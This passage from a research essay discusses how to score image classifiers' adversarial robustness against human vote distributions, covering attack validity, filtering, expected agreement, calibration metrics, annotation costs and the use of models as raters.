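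Three people looked at each attacked image and picked its main subject from four labels, including the real subject and the attacker's target. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 of the 5,400 images. If the classifier's task is to name the main subject, nearly every successful attack is valid.

But if the task is to name any object in the picture, "castle" is correct. The published success rates imply that 4,285 of the attacks fooled the classifier they were aimed at, and that 1,631 of these (38%) used a second object from the target class. Jiang and colleagues did not ask people whether they could see that object, so some of the 1,631 may still be errors. But even before the attack, other classifiers ranked the target class among their five most probable classes for an average of 36% of these images, compared with 1% to 3% of the other images.

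A researcher therefore has to define the task before collecting votes. Beyer and colleagues also describe a stricter version of their rule, in which the classifier's second and third choices must be in S too. On C, this would distinguish a classifier that ranks keyboard, mouse and monitor highest from one that ranks keyboard, ship and frog highest.

### Removing invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues remove attacked images that no longer fit their gold label, so the score becomes

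correct answers / (all images − invalid images).

The argument for removal is strongest for D, because an image that no longer looks like a horse can't test whether a classifier recognises horses.

With only four raters, though, removal depends partly on chance. An image stays if at least two raters choose the gold label. If the four raters were drawn at random from the 51 voters, this would happen 76% of the time for B, 64% for C and 34% for D. A single confident match also keeps an image, which would raise these chances. D could therefore easily stay in the test as a horse, although twice as many people see a deer.

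Fazlija and colleagues instead remove doubtful photographs before the attack. They kept 2,966 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, choosing those that showed a single ImageNet object according to the ReaL labels and that the classifier had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. The filtering only has to be done once for all attacks on that classifier. However, the 6% of images they kept are unusually easy, and the filter can't detect ambiguity that an attack creates.

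Their definition handles that later ambiguity by comparing the classifier's answer with the most common human answer to the attacked image. In the example, A and B are successful attacks. D is not a valid attack because the most common human answer has changed, and C is excluded because the original image had more than one correct label.

### Scoring against the human distribution

The remaining rules use all the votes. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, call one of them "accuracy in expectation". They studied whether language models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using test items that 100 people had labelled. If p(c) is the share of people who chose class c, a classifier's score on an image is

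p(h(x′)),

the chance that a randomly chosen person would give the same answer. Averaged over the four example images, this expected agreement is 74/204, or 36%. No classifier could reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. The best possible answers (cat, cat, mouse and deer) would score 132/204, or 65%, so the classifier achieves 56% of what is attainable.

Expected agreement has no threshold, so a small change in the votes causes only a small change in the score. Li and Michael's other accuracy measure counts only the most common answer as correct, so "keyboard" is wrong on C because of a single vote. If a new group of 51 people voted on C, "keyboard" would get the most votes about four times in ten.

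But expected agreement does not depend on a classifier's confidence. A classifier that is 51% sure of "cat" on B scores the same as one that is 99% sure. To measure whether the classifier's doubt matches people's, researchers have to compare its probabilities, q(c), with the vote shares. They can use cross-entropy, total variation distance or the Brier score, Σ (p(c) − q(c))². Lower is better for all three. Suppose that the example classifier gives 90% to its answer and 10% to the gold label on every image. Its total variation distance from the votes is 0.88 on A, 0.51 on B, 0.45 on C and 0.31 on D, or 0.54 on average. If it gave 60% and 40% instead, its answers would be the same but the average distance would fall to 0.26. This improvement is partly justified, because people really are divided on B, C and D. But the distance on A also falls, to 0.58, although the classifier still calls an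 obvious cat a dog. Researchers should therefore report a distance alongside a score for the answers.

Cross-entropy is very sensitive to rare votes. If a classifier gives a class a probability of zero and one person chooses it, the loss is infinite. Even if the classifier gives the class a probability of one in a million, three votes for it out of 51 add 0.81 nats to the loss. The Brier score stays finite. Pavlovic and colleagues report it alongside Kullback–Leibler divergence, and reject the more common expected calibration error because it uses only the most probable class.

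MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), the university's account of a study on language tasks with the University of Melbourne, recommends a "soft micro F1" score. The score is based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to several classes. Overlap is usually measured by taking the smaller of two degrees of membership. With that convention, and one set of probabilities per image, the score equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

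The same study found that a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence can be misleadingly high. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. On B, with 90% on "dog" and 10% on "cat", 1 minus the divergence is 0.77, while the overlap is only 0.49.

The researchers also tested the measures against lawyers' judgments. They asked lawyers which of two systems had classified a legal problem better, ranked the systems by those choices, and checked which measure produced the closest ranking. Soft micro F1 did well, but the test used only one private dataset, in which a problem could have several labels. Robustness researchers could run the same test by showing people an attacked image with two classifiers' answers and asking which answer is better.

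*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) describes studies that use a simpler method, reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement. Doing the same for attacked images would keep clear errors like A from being hidden in an average with B and C.

### The cost of fresh votes

Each attack on each classifier produces new images, which need new votes. The CIFAR-10H workers took about 640 hours to cast 51 votes on each of 10,000 images. At £9 an hour, the base rate that Fazlija and colleagues recommend, that work would cost roughly £5,750. Repeating it for all 98 models in Bunzel's comparison would cost about £560,000.

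Estimating expected agreement takes far fewer votes. One randomly chosen person per image is enough, because that person gives the classifier's answer with probability p(h(x′)). Over 10,000 images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, and the cost falls to about £110 per classifier. A second vote on each image would show how often two people agree, providing a human baseline like the one Reznik and colleagues used for generated pictures.

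Collecting fewer votes per image works only for estimating averages. A researcher needs many votes on an individual image to decide whether "dog" is an acceptable answer for image B, or whether image D is still valid.

There appears to be no public benchmark that records how people divide over the classes of images from standard robustness attacks. Several studies collect something close to it:

- Fazlija and colleagues' benchmark has more than 34,000 ratings, but people rated how real each image looked, not what it showed.
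- Jiang and colleagues collected three answers per image and report the majority.
- *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators compare each attacked image with an original and say whether both showed the "same item".
- Wei and colleagues' variMNIST has about six class votes per image, but its digits come from a generator built to divide people.

Any score against the human distribution on attacked photographs therefore requires a new collection of votes.

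### Exploiting ambiguous images

An attacker who knows the scoring rule can search for images that lower the score without exposing a mistake. Li and Michael show why this happens with cross-entropy. Even a perfect classifier, whose predicted distribution q matches the distribution of human votes p on every image, has a loss equal to the entropy of the votes. An attacker who maximizes the loss will therefore look for images on which people disagree.

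Subtracting the entropy of the human votes from the cross-entropy loss leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the classifier's prediction. A classifier that matches the vote distribution exactly then has zero loss on every image, so an attacker can't raise its loss just by making an image more ambiguous.

The same idea works for expected agreement, where the loss on an image is the number of votes for the most popular answer minus the number for the classifier's answer. The example classifier loses 49 votes on A, 8 on B, 1 on C and none on D. A accounts for 84% of the total loss, so an attacker gains most from images that people find clear.

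The voters who determine the most popular answer must be different from those who score the classifier. In a sample of 51 voters from an evenly divided population, the larger side averages 55.6% of the votes rather than 50%, so a classifier that gives either of the two equally good answers appears to reach only 90% of the attainable score. With six voters, it appears to reach 76%. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the votes to find the most popular answer and the other half to measure its share.

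Defenders can exploit ambiguity as well. Suppose two classifiers each get 7,000 of 10,000 attacked images right. If people reject 300 of the first classifier's failures as invalid, removing those images raises its score to 7,000/9,700, or 72%. If they reject 1,500 of the second's, its score rises to 7,000/8,500, or 82%. The second classifier may be better, since attackers had to change what people saw to fool it. But the gain could also come from images that were ambiguous before the attack. Human votes on the original and attacked versions would distinguish between these explanations. Scorers could also keep the rejected images and credit answers that match what people now see, so that the denominator stays at 10,000 for every classifier.

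### Unstable answers

A rule that accepts any correct label ignores the classifier's change of answer on C. This is reasonable for a program that tags photographs for a search engine, but not for a robot that must pick up the mouse every time. Evaluations should therefore report stability separately from the score for correct answers, using the share of images for which the classifier's answer after the attack, h(x′), differs from its answer before the attack, h(x).

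Some changes in a classifier's answer are justified, as on D. To allow for this, a researcher could subtract the change in people's votes from the change in the classifier's probabilities, measuring both by total variation distance. If people's votes don't change and the classifier's probabilities shift by 0.8, the unexplained change is 0.8. This measure is an illustration, and it would miss cases where people's votes and the classifier's probabilities shift by the same amount in different directions.

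*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for the human half of the comparison. The researchers asked people whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and later asked the same people about the photograph the caption described. Five people judged both versions of each of 225 items.

When the same people voted with captions and with photographs, the average entropy of their votes hardly changed (0.47 with captions, 0.54 with photographs), and the difference could be due to chance. Yet the average total variation distance between the two sets of votes was 0.48, and on 27 items all five people switched from one shared answer to another. Asking the same people about an image before and after an attack would likewise avoid mistaking differences between two groups of voters for an effect of the attack. However, five votes per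 item are too few to measure the shift on any one image.

### Hard but fair images

An agreement filter can throw out a real mistake. Suppose people divide over B as before, but the classifier answers "ship" with 99% confidence. Nobody sees a ship, but a rule that requires 95% agreement still discards the image because people disagree on whether it shows a cat or a dog.

Li and Michael raise the same concern about language datasets whose makers ask people to fool a model and keep only the examples on which other people agree. They found that models trained only on such data were about as accurate as models trained on ordinary data but much more overconfident, especially about items that divided people. Adding ordinary data to the training largely removed the overconfidence. The filter may be the cause, but the two kinds of data also differ in other ways, and people trying to fool a model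 may choose clear examples to begin with.

A robustness score should depend on whether people accept the classifier's answer, not on whether they agree with one another. No one voted for "ship" on example B, so that answer is a complete failure under both expected agreement and the rule that accepts any class with 25% of the votes.

### Mistakes that a crowd shares

All rules based on votes score classifiers wrongly if most people make the same mistake. If 45 of 51 people call a sidewinder a Saharan horned viper, a classifier that outputs "sidewinder" gets little credit under expected agreement and none under majority vote.

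To guard against this, Beyer and colleagues added the original label as a sixth rater for images that ImageNet labels as animals, because those labels draw indirectly on expert websites. They then used a statistical model to weight the six answers by each rater's estimated error rate. Adding the original label helps only where that label is right, and many of ImageNet's ferret and weasel labels are wrong.

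The purpose of the test determines whether the crowd's mistake matters. If a researcher wants to know whether people would notice the classifier's error, the crowd's answer is the right standard. If the classifier has to identify venomous snakes, the right standard is the snake's actual species. A photograph's source can establish the species, and adding faint noise to the image doesn't change it. An image generator's picture doesn't show a real snake, so experts can only judge what species it looks like.

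### Models as raters

Replacing people with a model saves money, but the model can miss alterations that people notice. Fazlija and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, to rate how real images looked. They put the cost of a human study of one attack at about £215 ($293), compared with at most $4.90 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated 96% of the unaltered images as real. It recognised 95% of the images from the most obvious attack as altered, but only 29% of those from the attack that people found hardest to spot. On average, people still rated those harder images as altered, while GPT-4o rated them as real.

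That test was about realism, but there is also reason to be cautious about using models to name objects. GPT-4, which Bartoldson and colleagues used as a fourth rater, chose the gold label much less often than the human raters did. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) reports that models which accept both images and text often fail to answer "none" when none of the offered labels fits. A rater that did this would keep images that no longer show any of the classes. One of the models also chose "bird" and "cat" too often on CIFAR-10, and another chose "horse" too often.

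If a set of models disagreed on the same images as people do, the models' votes could be used in place of human votes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested this with eight image classifiers. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight gave the same answer while people were divided.

This figure exaggerates the gap, because an image counted as dividing people if even one of about 51 voters dissented. The eight classifiers were unanimous on 83.5% of the images and the people on 35.7%. If every voter, human or machine, departed from the common answer at random 2% of the time, eight voters would be unanimous on 85% of the images and 51 voters on 36%. The difference in the number of voters could therefore produce nearly all of this result.

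Singh and Pakrashi's correlations are better evidence. Across CIFAR-10H and a set of faces, the uncertainty of single classifiers correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement among the eight classifiers predicted it only slightly better. Classifier uncertainty therefore carries some information about human disagreement, but not enough to replace a human vote on a particular image.

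More general models have the same weakness. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 openly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on their paired items. One matched the human majority on 91.4% of the captions but only 54.8% of the photographs. The models' probabilities also generally fitted the human votes less well for photographs. Much larger models may do better, but these studies don't test them on attacked images. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models are similarly unreliable at judging whether text attacks on other language models have succeeded.

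A model can still help choose which attacked images people should look at first. People would also have to vote on a random sample of the images it did not choose, since a model that makes the same mistake as the classifier on an image will not flag it.
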